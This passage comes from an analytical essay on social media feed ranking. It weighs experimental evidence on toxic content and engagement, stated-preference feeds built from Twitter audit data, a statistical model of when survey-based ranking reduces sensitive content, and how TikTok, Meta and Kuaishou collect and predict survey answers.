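These two experiments also weaken an argument that Cunningham attributes to "hard-headed engineers", who say that engagement reveals what users want and that judging quality is paternalistic. Returning to a platform is also behaviour, so an engineer who trusts only behaviour should still demote clickbait once users start returning less often, but would have no such reason to demote nudity if it keeps people coming back.

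However, neither company's experiment shows that sensitive content attracts users. To test this, researchers have to remove some of it and see whether users leave.

### What happens when hostile posts disappear?

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run without the platforms' help. In July 2022 the researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people did. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants, without telling them.

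The software estimated what fraction of human raters would call each post or comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. It hid everything that scored above 0.3, usually in under half a second. This removed 6.6% of the text that the platforms tried to show and cut average toxicity by 73%. The platforms' algorithms did not compensate by sending more toxic content.

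Hiding toxic comments reduced time on Facebook by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, or 7%, even though toxic comments by definition make people want to leave. Time on Twitter did not change significantly, but people opened it 1.4 fewer times a day, from an average of 5.6. They saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social sites, where the extension hid nothing. The effects were larger among people whose feeds had been more toxic.

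A combined index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The drop was steady over the six weeks, with no sign of the recovery YouTube had after its demotion, though six weeks may be too short for one. In an alternative calculation that allowed for correlation between the same person's engagement on different days, the drop in the index was significant only at the 10% level.

These findings measure behaviour, not what users say they like. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give the example of a user who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments underneath and perhaps replying. Hiding the posts would reduce this user's engagement but leave them better off. When the experiment ended, the researchers asked participants how much they valued another month with the extension. The answers of those whose toxic posts had been hidden did not differ significantly from the others'.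 Only about half of the participants took this survey, so it could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a much larger experiment in India, run with a TikTok-like platform of about 200 million users, called "TipTop" in the paper. Two million randomly chosen users received posts picked at random instead of personalised ones, while six million kept the usual algorithm. To find posts attacking India's Muslim minority, Kalra counted a post as toxic if the platform classed it as political and Google's Perspective software, which scores text for toxicity, rated it as abusive.

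Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts, but they also spent 35% less time on the platform. The effect depended on how many toxic posts people had seen before the experiment. Among those who had seen the most, users with the usual algorithm saw 38 in a month and users with random feeds saw about half as many. Among those who had seen the fewest, the random feed increased the number from 10 to 13.

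The 35% fall is weak evidence of demand for hatred, because the random feed also removed each user's favourite music, jokes and religious posts. Users' sharing is better evidence. The chance that a user would share a toxic post after seeing one rose by 18%, which Kalra takes to mean that interested users sought out posts the algorithm no longer supplied. People who had rarely seen such posts did not share more of them when the random feed showed them more. Both results suggest that a minority of users had a settled taste for this material and that exposure did not easily create that taste in others.

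The users with the most toxic feeds also cut their overall viewing the most, by 23%, and reported spending more time on other platforms. In another version of the paper's abstract, Kalra attributes the fall in toxic exposure mainly to these users' reduced activity. They may have cut back because they missed the hateful posts. Their feeds may also have matched their interests unusually well in general, so that they lost more when shown random posts.

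The best evidence against a general appetite for hostility comes from Nextdoor, a network where people talk to their neighbours under their real names. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials with 100,000 users each. In 2022, Nextdoor hid comments that a member had reported and that its software predicted moderators would remove. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%, because most people had already seen a comment by the time someone reported it. From November 2023, Nextdoor instead scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared and kept the offensive ones out of the newsfeed, which reduced views of offensive posts by 95%.

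Neither trial found a significant effect on visits or on how much people read or wrote. The trials could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, less than half the size of the drop in the browser-extension study. Users in the first trial could click to see the hidden comments and did so less than 1% of the time, although people seldom change defaults of any kind.

The results probably differ because the interventions removed different amounts of hostility. Before the first Nextdoor trial, a typical user saw about two reported comments a month out of roughly 330 comment views, or under 1%, while the browser extension hid 6.6% of all text. Nextdoor's second filter also used a threshold of 0.7 on a similar scale, so milder rudeness stayed visible. Hostility may help hold people's attention on Twitter or Facebook, where it is common, but make no difference on a network where people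 mostly discuss local matters with neighbours who know their address.

### Swearing and hatred

Few experiments have both changed how much hostility people see and asked how they felt about it. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes one on Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter. A chronological feed and a feed designed to diversify extreme content both showed people less contentious material than an engagement-based feed did, and still gave them a positive experience. So people can enjoy a feed with less hostility, though they might have enjoyed some of the hostile posts too.

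The closest public test of Cunningham's claim is a second experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, a survey of about 4,000 American adults. Participants practised copying social media posts, supposedly to qualify for a longer paid task. One group copied a sentence declaring hatred of Black people, and its comparison group copied the same sentence about Mondays. Another group copied an obscene insult, and its comparison group copied "You are very misguided."

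The researchers recorded whether people clicked to see the comments below the post, which earned them nothing. They also asked people how much pay they would want for copying 100 similar posts, and had them rate how entertaining the practice posts were from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Hateful post compared with neutral version | Obscene post compared with polite version |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the comments | 9.4 percentage points more | 2.8 points more (not significant) |
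| Pay wanted for 100 posts | $0.62 more | $0.03 more (not significant) |
| Entertainment rating | 23.9 against 35.2 | 38.9 against 33.8 |

People were more curious about the hateful post but found it less entertaining, and they seemed to want slightly more money to read others like it. This fits Zuckerberg's description of posts that people engage with but dislike. The obscene post fits Cunningham's claim better, since people rated it more entertaining than the polite version and wanted no extra money to read more like it.

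The test used only one post of each kind, and "I hate Mondays" is a familiar joke, which may have raised the score the hateful post was compared with. The difference in pay was no longer significant once the researchers excluded participants from a pilot study. Participants were not choosing posts for their own feeds, and the survey included no nudity or partisan politics.

Even so, the results suggest that "sensitive content" is too broad a category to ask users about. When the two experiments are weighted equally, the toxic posts average 31.4 for entertainment and the milder versions 34.5. A platform that looked only at those averages would conclude that users were nearly indifferent, even though they enjoyed the swearing and disliked the hatred.

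## When does adding stated preferences to a ranking reduce sensitive content?

Adding survey answers to an engagement ranking can either reduce or increase the sensitive content in a feed. Suppose two posts are equally likely to draw clicks and comments, and one of them is a revealing photo. If people tend to give such photos lower survey scores, a survey term will push the photo down. If they tend to give them higher scores, a survey term of modest weight will push it up, and the platform will show more nudity.

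*Thinking About Tradeoffs?* (Cunningham, 2023) derives how much of two outcomes, such as likes and comments, a feed gets when it ranks posts by a weighted sum of both. The same method works for a property outside the sum, such as how sensitive a post is.

### The condition

Take all the posts that could appear in one user's feed. Each has an engagement score e, a predicted survey score s and a degree of sensitivity x. Assume that each of these has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and any relationship between them is a straight line plus random scatter. Three correlations then describe the posts:

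- a = corr(e, x), which is positive if engaging posts tend to be sensitive
- b = corr(s, x), which is positive if users tend to rate sensitive posts highly
- c = corr(e, s), which is positive if engagement and survey scores tend to agree

The platform ranks posts by v = e + λs, where λ is the weight on the survey score. The effect on sensitivity follows in three steps:

1. The covariance of sensitivity with the ranking score is a + λb.
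2. The variance of the ranking score is 1 + λ² + 2λc.
3. For normal variables, the posts above any cut-off have a mean sensitivity of k × (a + λb)/√(1 + λ² + 2λc).

The multiplier k depends only on how selective the feed is, and is about 1.75 if the feed shows the top tenth of posts. Because λ does not affect k, the fraction alone is enough to compare rankings.

With no survey term, the fraction equals a and its slope is b − ac. A small survey weight therefore reduces sensitivity only if b is less than ac, which is the correlation that survey scores would have with sensitivity if engagement were the only link between them. This means that, among equally engaging posts, users must rate the sensitive ones lower.

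The table gives the fraction's value when a = 0.3. The numbers here and in the later examples are illustrations, not measurements.

| Users' view of sensitive posts | b | c | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | Survey score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike them | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.06 | −0.20 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Like them mildly | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
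| Like them strongly | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Survey score closely tracks engagement | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

If the feed shows the top tenth of posts, a value of 0.30 means the posts shown are on average 0.53 standard deviations more sensitive than the whole pool. With a value of 0.06, the difference is 0.11 standard deviations.

Sensitivity falls even when users are neutral, because half of the ranking now depends on something unrelated to sensitivity. When users mildly like sensitive posts, sensitivity rises from 0.30 to about 0.32 at a weight of 0.46, returns to 0.30 at about 1.3 and falls below that at higher weights. A platform that tried a small weight, saw more nudity and abandoned surveys would have missed the reduction at higher weights. When b exceeds a, as in the fourth row, no positive weight reduces sensitivity.

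A survey term could therefore reduce sensitive content even if users often like it, as Cunningham claims. This would happen if b were 0.05, for example, which would mean that users liked such posts slightly. Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by stated preference alone reduced angry, partisan and hostile ones, which implies only that b was below a. Users may still have liked those tweets somewhat, and a small survey weight might not have reduced them.

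The platform also influences b through its choice of question. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a large video platform how likely they were to return to view more posts like the one they had just seen. If nudity brings people back, as Cunningham believes, this question should favour it more than a question about whether a post is good for the world.

Platforms have a good statistical reason to keep the weight on a survey score small. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) shows that, in a simple model, the best weight for users is proportional to how well a signal reflects what they value, divided by the variance of the errors in predicting that signal. If a survey answer reflected value twice as well as a click but its prediction had four times the error variance, it should get half the click's weight. Survey answers are hard to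 predict because they are scarce, so a platform following this rule could easily end up with the small weights at which mild liking increases sensitive content.

### When the survey score is mostly engagement

In the last row of the table, the survey score is nearly a copy of the engagement score. Here b equals ac exactly, so a small survey weight changes almost nothing. Equal weights lower the value only to 0.29, and even ranking by the survey score alone leaves it at 0.27. Cunningham calls such a trade-off "tight", meaning that the two predictions correlate so closely that changing the weights hardly changes which posts the feed shows. With equal weights, the top posts also keep 97% of their advantage in predicted engagement, compared with 81% when c is 0.3.

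Survey models can come close to simply reweighting engagement predictions, because those predictions are convenient inputs when there are few survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked viewers how well a video matched their interests. Engineers trained a small model on the answers, using the main ranking model's predictions and some new features as inputs. If such a survey score were only a weighted sum of the existing predictions, adding it to the ranking would be the same as changing the engagement weights. That might help, for instance by making shares count for less, but it would add no new information about the post.

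In Meta's test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%, while violations of the platform's rules fell by only 0.34%. A high c would produce this pattern, but the test is weak evidence of a high c because posts that break the rules are a different category from permitted sensitive posts, and users asked about their interests have little reason to mark down a lewd video on a subject they enjoy.

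Raw survey answers can look independent of engagement even when predicted survey scores are not. Bakhshi and colleagues found that their survey answers shared little information with any engagement signal, yet their model for predicting those answers included engagement predictions among its inputs. Individual answers and clicks are noisy, and prediction removes much of the noise. Suppose predicted survey scores correlate 0.2 with real answers, as one platform reported to Cunningham and colleagues, and 0.9 with the engagement score. If the prediction errors are unrelated to engagement, the real answers will correlate only 0.18 with the engagement score. To lower c, a survey model needs inputs that the engagement predictions lack. Bakhshi and colleagues' model also included signs of negative feedback, and reported content fell by 1.36% in their test.

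### Why the correlations are hard to measure

A platform could check the condition in advance if it knew a, b and c, but it can't estimate them from only the posts that users see. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this problem for engagement and quality, and it applies to surveys too. A post with a poor survey score reaches the top of the feed only if its engagement score is very high, so the two scores can appear negatively correlated among the posts shown. If their correlation is 0.3 across all candidate posts and the feed shows the top tenth by e + s, the correlation among the posts shown is about −0.52. The platform can avoid this by using the scores of every candidate, including those it never showed, but outside researchers usually can't because they see only the feed.

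Pooling users causes a different error. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, report that on Instagram the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer has liked posts in the past. Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer rather than the post. If people who like everything also rate everything highly, c will look high across the platform, even though this tendency doesn't affect the order of posts in any one person's feed. The three correlations need to be measured across posts competing for the same person's attention.

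Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a simpler check of whether changes that raise engagement also raise survey ratings, but this reveals little about sensitive posts. Engagement and survey scores have the same positive correlation in the first four rows of the table, yet sensitivity falls in some of those rows and rises in others.

### Prevalence and unwanted exposure

The calculation so far has treated users as alike. In practice, b is negative for some people and positive for others, and a personalised survey model can move their feeds in opposite directions. Two measures of success then give different results. Prevalence is the share of all views on a platform that go to a given kind of content. Unwanted exposure is the number of views of that content by people who say they do not want it.

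In a hypothetical group of 100 users, each person views 100 posts a week, 10 of them sensitive. Thirty users object to sensitive posts and the other 70 don't. The table compares a personalised survey term with a demotion that cuts the number of sensitive posts everyone sees by a fifth.

| | Seen by each objector | Seen by each other user | Total sensitive views | Unwanted views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
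| Before | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Personalised survey term | 2 | 13 | 970 | 60 |
| Same demotion for everyone | 8 | 8 | 800 | 240 |

The survey term cuts unwanted exposure by 80%, even though it lowers prevalence only from 10% to 9.7%, a relative drop of 3%. The uniform demotion lowers prevalence far more but is much less effective for the people who objected.

Which result is better depends on the platform's reason for acting. Advertisers and journalists may care about how much nudity a platform shows in total, and Cunningham and colleagues list the prevalence of rule-breaking views among typical company-wide goals. A company that judged sensitive content by the total amount shown would probably call the survey term a failure. I think unwanted exposure is the fairer test of a policy justified as giving users what they want, although it doesn't count harm to people who do want the content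 or to people outside the audience.

The gain for objectors depends on how well the model identifies them. If it predicted the same answer for everyone, the answers of the 70% who don't mind could raise the scores of sensitive posts in all 100 feeds.

A user-level survey such as Meta's seven-day one can also miss the improvement, because it measures the percentage of people who report a problem. In the example, every objector still sees two sensitive posts, so the percentage who saw at least one stays at 100%. A question about frequency or severity would detect the improvement better. In a 2020 Instagram experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues, recent product changes had reduced how severe users said bullying was, but not its prevalence.

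Some platforms consider more than the average. Cunningham and colleagues describe a change to YouTube's recommendations that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it. *CLEAR* (2026) describes an Instagram system that lets people edit a list of their interests. One of its experiments measured how often users' suppressed interests reappeared the same day, which is close to a measure of unwanted exposure.

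Any such measure needs evidence of what each person wants. If a platform used its ranking model's predictions as that evidence, it would count an unwanted post as wanted whenever the model wrongly predicted that the person wanted it. New survey answers would reveal these errors.

### What the covariances leave out

Real feeds use more complex formulas than the simple sum. Chen and colleagues report that Instagram's formula also multiplies some groups of terms together and includes terms that take effect mainly above or below a baseline. Instagram's engineers tune the weights jointly, so adding one term changes the best weights for the others. If they respond to a survey term by raising the weight on comments, for example, some of the hostile posts may return.

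Bakhshi and colleagues' survey score gives a post a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76, and a growing penalty as that chance falls further below 0.38. Posts between these thresholds get neither. If users mildly disliked revealing photos and the model predicted a chance of around 0.45 for those photos, the survey score would not demote them, even though b was negative.

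Extreme posts can also break the assumption of normality. Cunningham simulated several other distributions and found that the trade-offs kept roughly the same shape, but all of those distributions were symmetric. Suppose one post in 1,000 is obscene, and these posts average three standard deviations more predicted engagement than the rest. The correlation between obscenity and engagement is then only about 0.09. Using that correlation, the formula gives obscene posts a 0.9% share of the top 1% of the ranking. Their true share would be about 7%, so a platform worried about rare, extreme posts should count them directly.

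The covariance calculation holds the pool of posts fixed, so its largest omission is probably how the people who make the posts respond to the ranking. According to leaked Facebook documents that Milli, Pierson and Garg quote, European political parties felt that a change to the algorithm had forced them to be more negative. In the researchers' model, two competing producers put equal effort into attracting engagement, so neither gains an advantage and the ranking stays the same. But if that effort consists of writing angrier posts, the whole pool becomes more hostile.

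Attention also affects how much people post. Srinivasan (2023) found that people on Reddit and TikTok more than doubled their output for a month after one of their posts went viral. If a survey term stops insults from spreading widely, the people who write them may write fewer, and hostility could eventually fall further than the first test suggests. Where users like the insults, the same process could amplify an initial rise in hostility.

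## What would a feed look like if it were ranked by what users say they want?

The fullest public attempt to rank a feed by users' own answers is a simulation by Milli and colleagues. They collected the data in February 2023, before Twitter became X, and published the final version in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They compared three feeds for the same people: the one Twitter's algorithm chose, a chronological one, and one of the tweets each person said they most wanted to see.

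### How the audit worked

The researchers recruited 806 American adults through a website for paid online tasks. All used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their engagement-ranked feed while an overlay kept them from reading the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets of each participant's chronological feed. People could take part up to four times over 17 days, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

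Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two feeds mixed in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). For political tweets, they also judged which way the tweet leaned and whether it expressed hostility towards the side its author opposed. The audit calls this hostility out-group animosity, and its target can be the reader's opponents or the reader's own side. Finally, participants answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like this one.

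### Twitter's ranking against chronological order

In Twitter's engagement feed, 26% of tweets expressed some anger, compared with 18% in the chronological feed. The ranking raised expressed anger by about 0.19 points on a 0–4 scale, or 0.47 standard deviations (SD). It raised partisanship and out-group animosity by 0.24 SD each. The SD measures how much users differed in their average answers about their chronological tweets, and for anger it is about 0.40 points.

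These units make the effects look fairly large because averages vary less than single tweets. Measured against the spread among single tweets, the rise in anger would be only about 0.21 SD.

Users wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 SD. They said yes to 65% of the algorithm's tweets and 63% of the chronological ones, and no to 13% of each. They wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 SD, and rejected 22% of them, compared with 16% in the chronological feed. They still wanted 56% of the political tweets the algorithm chose. They did not dislike politics in general, since they wanted 60% of political tweets in the chronological feed, compared with 63% of all tweets there.

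*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a later audit, followed 243 X users in late 2023 and found that news in the algorithmic feed was less extreme, and less in line with the user's own politics, than news in the chronological feed. The earlier finding on partisanship can still hold, because this audit looked only at news, and a feed can contain milder news and angrier politics at the same time. Twitter's algorithm also showed little news. In the data from Milli and colleagues, the news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in chronological feeds and 14 times in engagement feeds, while several political commentators appeared more often in engagement feeds. An eight-week Bluesky experiment with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans, described by Northwestern University, supports the Twitter audit's finding on divisive content.

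### What users' answers changed

To build the third feed, the researchers pooled each user's two sets of tweets. The sets had 2.35 tweets in common on average, so each pool held about 18 different tweets. The researchers scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then took the ten highest, breaking ties at random. The table shows how many standard deviations this feed and a variant, explained below, differed from the chronological feed.

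| Outcome | Engagement feed | Stated-preference feed | Variant with tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Wanted, all tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Wanted, political tweets | −0.18 | +0.79 | +0.81 |

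The stated-preference feed was much less angry and hostile than Twitter's engagement feed, but slightly more so than the chronological feed. Hostile tweets made up 11.6% of the engagement feed, 9.3% of the stated-preference feed and 8.5% of the chronological feed.

Part of the improvement over Twitter's feed came from the pool of candidate tweets, half of which came from the chronological feed. Ten tweets drawn at random from this pool would score about halfway between the two original feeds, at roughly +0.24 for anger and +0.12 for animosity. The stated-preference feed scored well below both figures, so in this pool users' survey answers were negatively correlated with anger and hostility, rather than just less correlated with them than engagement was.

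The gain of 1.1 SD in how much users wanted the tweets is less informative. The researchers used the same answers to choose the tweets and to measure the result, so a large gain was almost guaranteed. Some answers would also change if the researchers asked again, so a second survey would probably show a smaller gain.

The three-point scale also made the simulated feed more of a filter than a ranking. Users wanted about 64% of the tweets, or roughly 11 of the 18, so a typical user wanted more tweets than the feed could hold. The method could remove tweets that users rejected, but it could not separate the tweets they loved from those they found acceptable.

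### Attacks on the other side remained

The stated-preference feed was less hostile almost entirely because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, such as tweets insulting Democrats in a Democrat's feed. Attacks on the other side made up 34% of political tweets in the engagement feed and 33% in the stated-preference feed.

Readers may have been rejecting tweets from political opponents in general, rather than hostility itself. Attacks on a reader's side come mainly from the other side, so rejecting most of the other side's tweets, polite or rude, would also remove many attacks. The stated-preference feed did contain the smallest share of tweets from the other side and the largest share from the reader's own. Twitter's algorithm had the opposite effect for left-leaning users, raising right-leaning tweets from 8% of the political tweets in their chronological feeds to 16% in their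 engagement feeds. For right-leaning users, left-leaning tweets made up 21% of the political tweets in both feeds.

Milli and colleagues contrast their finding with Agan and colleagues' work on Facebook, where users' ratings favoured their own race or religion less than the ranking did. Favouring one's own political side may be a considered preference more than an impulse. If so, giving people more time to reflect would not remove it.

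Whether the stated-preference feed is an improvement depends on the aim. The attacks it removed were mostly ones readers did not want, so it reduced unwanted exposure. But it did little to reduce how much contempt each side reads about the other. The researchers found no significant difference between this feed and Twitter's in how tweets changed readers' feelings about either side.

Asking users about whole feeds might produce a less one-sided result than asking about single tweets. In the study by Kim and colleagues, for example, participants built feeds for invented characters, and those feeds did not reduce exposure to opposing views.

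### A tie-break against hostility

The variant in the last column of the table subtracts half a point from any tweet that expresses out-group animosity. This penalty mostly works as a tie-break, because a hostile tweet the user wants still scores 0.5, below other wanted tweets but above any the user is indifferent to.

This ranking cut the share of political tweets that attacked the other side from 33% to 17%. Hostile tweets fell to 5.4% of the feed, lower than in the chronological feed, and the ranking satisfied users' stated preferences as well as before. Readers also felt slightly better about the other side than they did after reading chronological tweets.

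The tie-break can reduce attacks when a user wants more tweets than the feed has room for. If a user wants 12 tweets, three of which attack the other party, a random selection of ten would include 2.5 attacks on average. The tie-break places the nine tweets without attacks first, so only one attack gets in. If the user wanted 600 tweets in the same proportions, the tie-break could fill all ten places without any attacks.

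However, the tie-break appears to leave users no worse off partly because the scale is so coarse. Someone might answer "yes" both to an attack they find hilarious and to a recipe they would barely miss. Replacing the attack with the recipe leaves their score unchanged but makes the feed worse for them. A five-point question might reveal this loss. The tie-break also adds a goal that the researchers chose and users did not ask for. The case for it is that it reduces hostility while overriding users' preferences much less than a general demotion would.

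A platform would need software to find the hostile tweets, since it could not ask users about each one. This seems feasible, because when the researchers replaced readers' judgments with labels from GPT-4, a language model, the estimated effect of Twitter's ranking on animosity hardly changed.

### How far can the simulation be trusted?

The main limitation is the small pool of twenty candidate tweets, half of them picked for engagement. Milli and colleagues suggest that users might welcome polite tweets from the other side, but they found few in this pool. A platform could search thousands of tweets, which might produce a more balanced feed or supply many more of the attacks that people enjoy. We cannot tell from the audit which would happen, because its yes-or-no answers do not show whether people would rank those attacks above other tweets they wanted.

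A platform would also have to predict most answers, whereas the simulation used the real ones. Prediction errors would reduce the gain, while a larger pool of posts would increase it. If ratings followed a bell curve, picking the best ten of 18 posts with perfect knowledge would raise the average rating by about 0.7 standard deviations of individual post ratings. Picking ten of 1,000 using predictions that correlate only 0.2 with real answers would raise it by about 0.5. A real system could therefore come fairly close to the simulated gain even with poor predictions. But its errors might not be random. A model trained partly on clicks could overestimate how much people want hostile posts, and a large pool could contain many such posts for it to rank too highly.

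February 2023 was also an unusual month on Twitter. Elon Musk, the company's owner, appeared 1,387 times in participants' engagement feeds (roughly 8% of the places) and 151 times in their chronological feeds. The next most common account in the engagement feeds was the US president's, with 295 appearances. The news site Platformer had reported that Twitter was artificially boosting Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, the "engagement" feed ranked tweets partly by whether the owner wrote them, so some of its faults may not apply to engagement ranking in general.

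Among the participants, 53% were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of regular Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Only 188 of the 806 participants leaned right. This political imbalance matters less than it might, because the stated-preference feed had almost the same effect on both groups' feelings about the other side (−0.10 SD on the left and −0.09 SD on the right). The sample is a weaker basis for conclusions about people who rarely use Twitter or about other countries.

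Most importantly, nobody used the simulated feed. Participants spent half an hour reading every tweet and answering questions about each one, while in ordinary use they would skip many. The audit could not measure whether they would have returned less often, whether people would have written different tweets, or whether any change in feeling would have lasted. Evidence from ordinary feeds on lasting effects is mixed. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, chronological feeds had no significant effect on hostility between the parties. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's algorithm shifted some political opinions to the right but did not change how people felt about the other party.

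### Live feeds

Researchers have since re-ranked live feeds, but mostly by their own criteria. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a classifier to move hostile political posts up or down the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Changing their exposure to these posts shifted their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Participants shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while browsing.

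The six-month trial by Stray and colleagues narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points. One of its five rankings resembled a survey-based feed because it replaced political posts with ones that average Republicans and average Democrats would both supposedly find valuable. But a language model made those judgments, not users, and this ranking did not significantly reduce polarization on its own. Across all five rankings, participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences, an effect that the simulated tie-break could not measure.

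Other tools start with users' general values. *Alexandria* (2025) presents a browser extension that collects about 70 posts from a user's X feed and reorders them by values the user chooses to promote or demote. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reordered posts from participants' X feeds by the values each participant scored highest on in a questionnaire. Participants then saw this feed beside the engagement-ranked one and said which contained more content reflecting a given value. This tests whether the reordering reflects the value, but someone who cares about kindness may still prefer the engagement-ranked feed.

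In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe an ideal feed, used software to fill it with real Bluesky posts, and had them rate the posts. Some participants also answered an AI interviewer's questions about details such as how much sarcasm to allow. These participants wanted 56% of the posts in the feeds built after the interview and rejected 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feeds built from their first descriptions. Overall, 48% preferred the later feed and 29% preferred the earlier one.

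Twitter's ranking in 2023 did better on similar measures: readers wanted 65% of the tweets and rejected 13%. The comparison is rough because more than half of those tweets came from accounts the reader followed. Still, following an account is also a way of stating a preference, and it may be more informative to a platform than a written description.

The closest live test involved only 15 people. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension for Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users tell it what they want to see more of or avoid, and occasionally answer a prompt about whether a video fits. The extension imitates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm, and also adds or removes videos directly. In a ten-day trial, the comparison group could also state preferences, but had to remember to do so and start each adjustment themselves.

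Videos that users wanted made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% in the comparison group. Some of this difference arose because the extension inserts matching videos. Watch time is better evidence, because users could have skipped the inserted videos. Wanted videos took up 58.7% of watch time with Compass and 21.0% without it. These shares imply that Compass users watched wanted videos about 1.5 times as long as other videos, on average, while the comparison group watched both kinds for about the same time. With so few people, a couple of unusual users could have produced much of that difference.

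## What happened when platforms put survey answers into their ranking?

Unlike the Twitter simulation, a working feed has to rely mostly on predicted survey answers. Each step from the question to the ranking can weaken or distort what users said. Engineers at TikTok, Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have recently described how they use these predictions in ranking and what happened in live tests.

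### Collecting answers and correcting for who gives them

Survey answers are scarce. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe a Kuaishou survey that appears on about 0.5% of video views and gets a response less than 2% of the time, which yields at most one answer for every 10,000 views. The question is "Are you satisfied with this video?", and viewers can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain.

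Kuaishou surveys people only after they have watched a video for seven seconds or reached its halfway point, so that they judge something they have seen. But this rule excludes longer videos that viewers swiped away in disgust after two seconds, which may include the sensitive videos people object to most. At Meta, Bakhshi and colleagues showed their survey at random, even after videos that people had skipped.

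People who answer surveys also differ from people who ignore them. The usual correction is to estimate how likely each person is to respond, then give more weight to answers from people who rarely do. Suppose a platform shows a survey 10,000 times to keen respondents and 10,000 times to reluctant ones. The keen group answers 4% of the time and calls 10% of videos inappropriate, while the reluctant group answers 1% of the time and calls 5% inappropriate. The platform receives 500 answers, including 45 complaints, for an apparent complaint rate of 9%. If each answer from the keen group counts 25 times and each from the reluctant group counts 100 times, the estimate falls to 7.5%, the true average for the two groups.

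In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) applied this correction at TikTok. One of their surveys asks whether a video is suitable for the platform. Users who answer "no" or "only for 18+" then pick a reason, such as sexually suggestive, hateful, violent, spammy or uninteresting.

Weighting corrects for nonresponse only if people who don't answer the survey would have given similar answers to those who do and who look like them in the data. Bakhshi and colleagues balanced their sample on age, region, activity and time on the platform. However, someone who closes the app because a video upset them may match someone who stays to take the survey on all four traits, even though the two might answer differently.

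### Predicting the missing answers

Next, engineers train a model to predict the answers from what the platform knows about the user and the post. They usually simplify the scale first. Bakhshi and colleagues counted the top two answers on a five-point scale as "yes" and the bottom two as "no", and discarded the neutral ones because including them made the model less accurate. TikTok's model makes a separate prediction for each type of complaint, so the company can penalise sexual videos more or less heavily than dull ones.

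One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, which means they explained only 4% of the variation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model this accurate will correctly pick which of two random posts a user would rate higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Weak predictions can improve a feed when there are thousands of posts to choose from, but they are a poor basis for demoting particular posts. Suppose a platform demotes the tenth of posts that it predicts a user would rate worst. Only about 17% of those posts would be in the tenth the user would actually rate worst, compared with 10% if the platform chose at random.

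The true accuracy is probably somewhat higher, because survey answers are noisy. If a person's answers to the same question on two occasions correlate at 0.5, a model that correlates at 0.2 with a single answer correlates at about 0.28 with that person's settled opinion. But several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics. A model that averages 0.2 could therefore be less accurate on the posts people argue about.

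Facebook's model for Reels, its short videos, did better. Meta compared it with an older rule of thumb for guessing users' interests:

| Measure | Older rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
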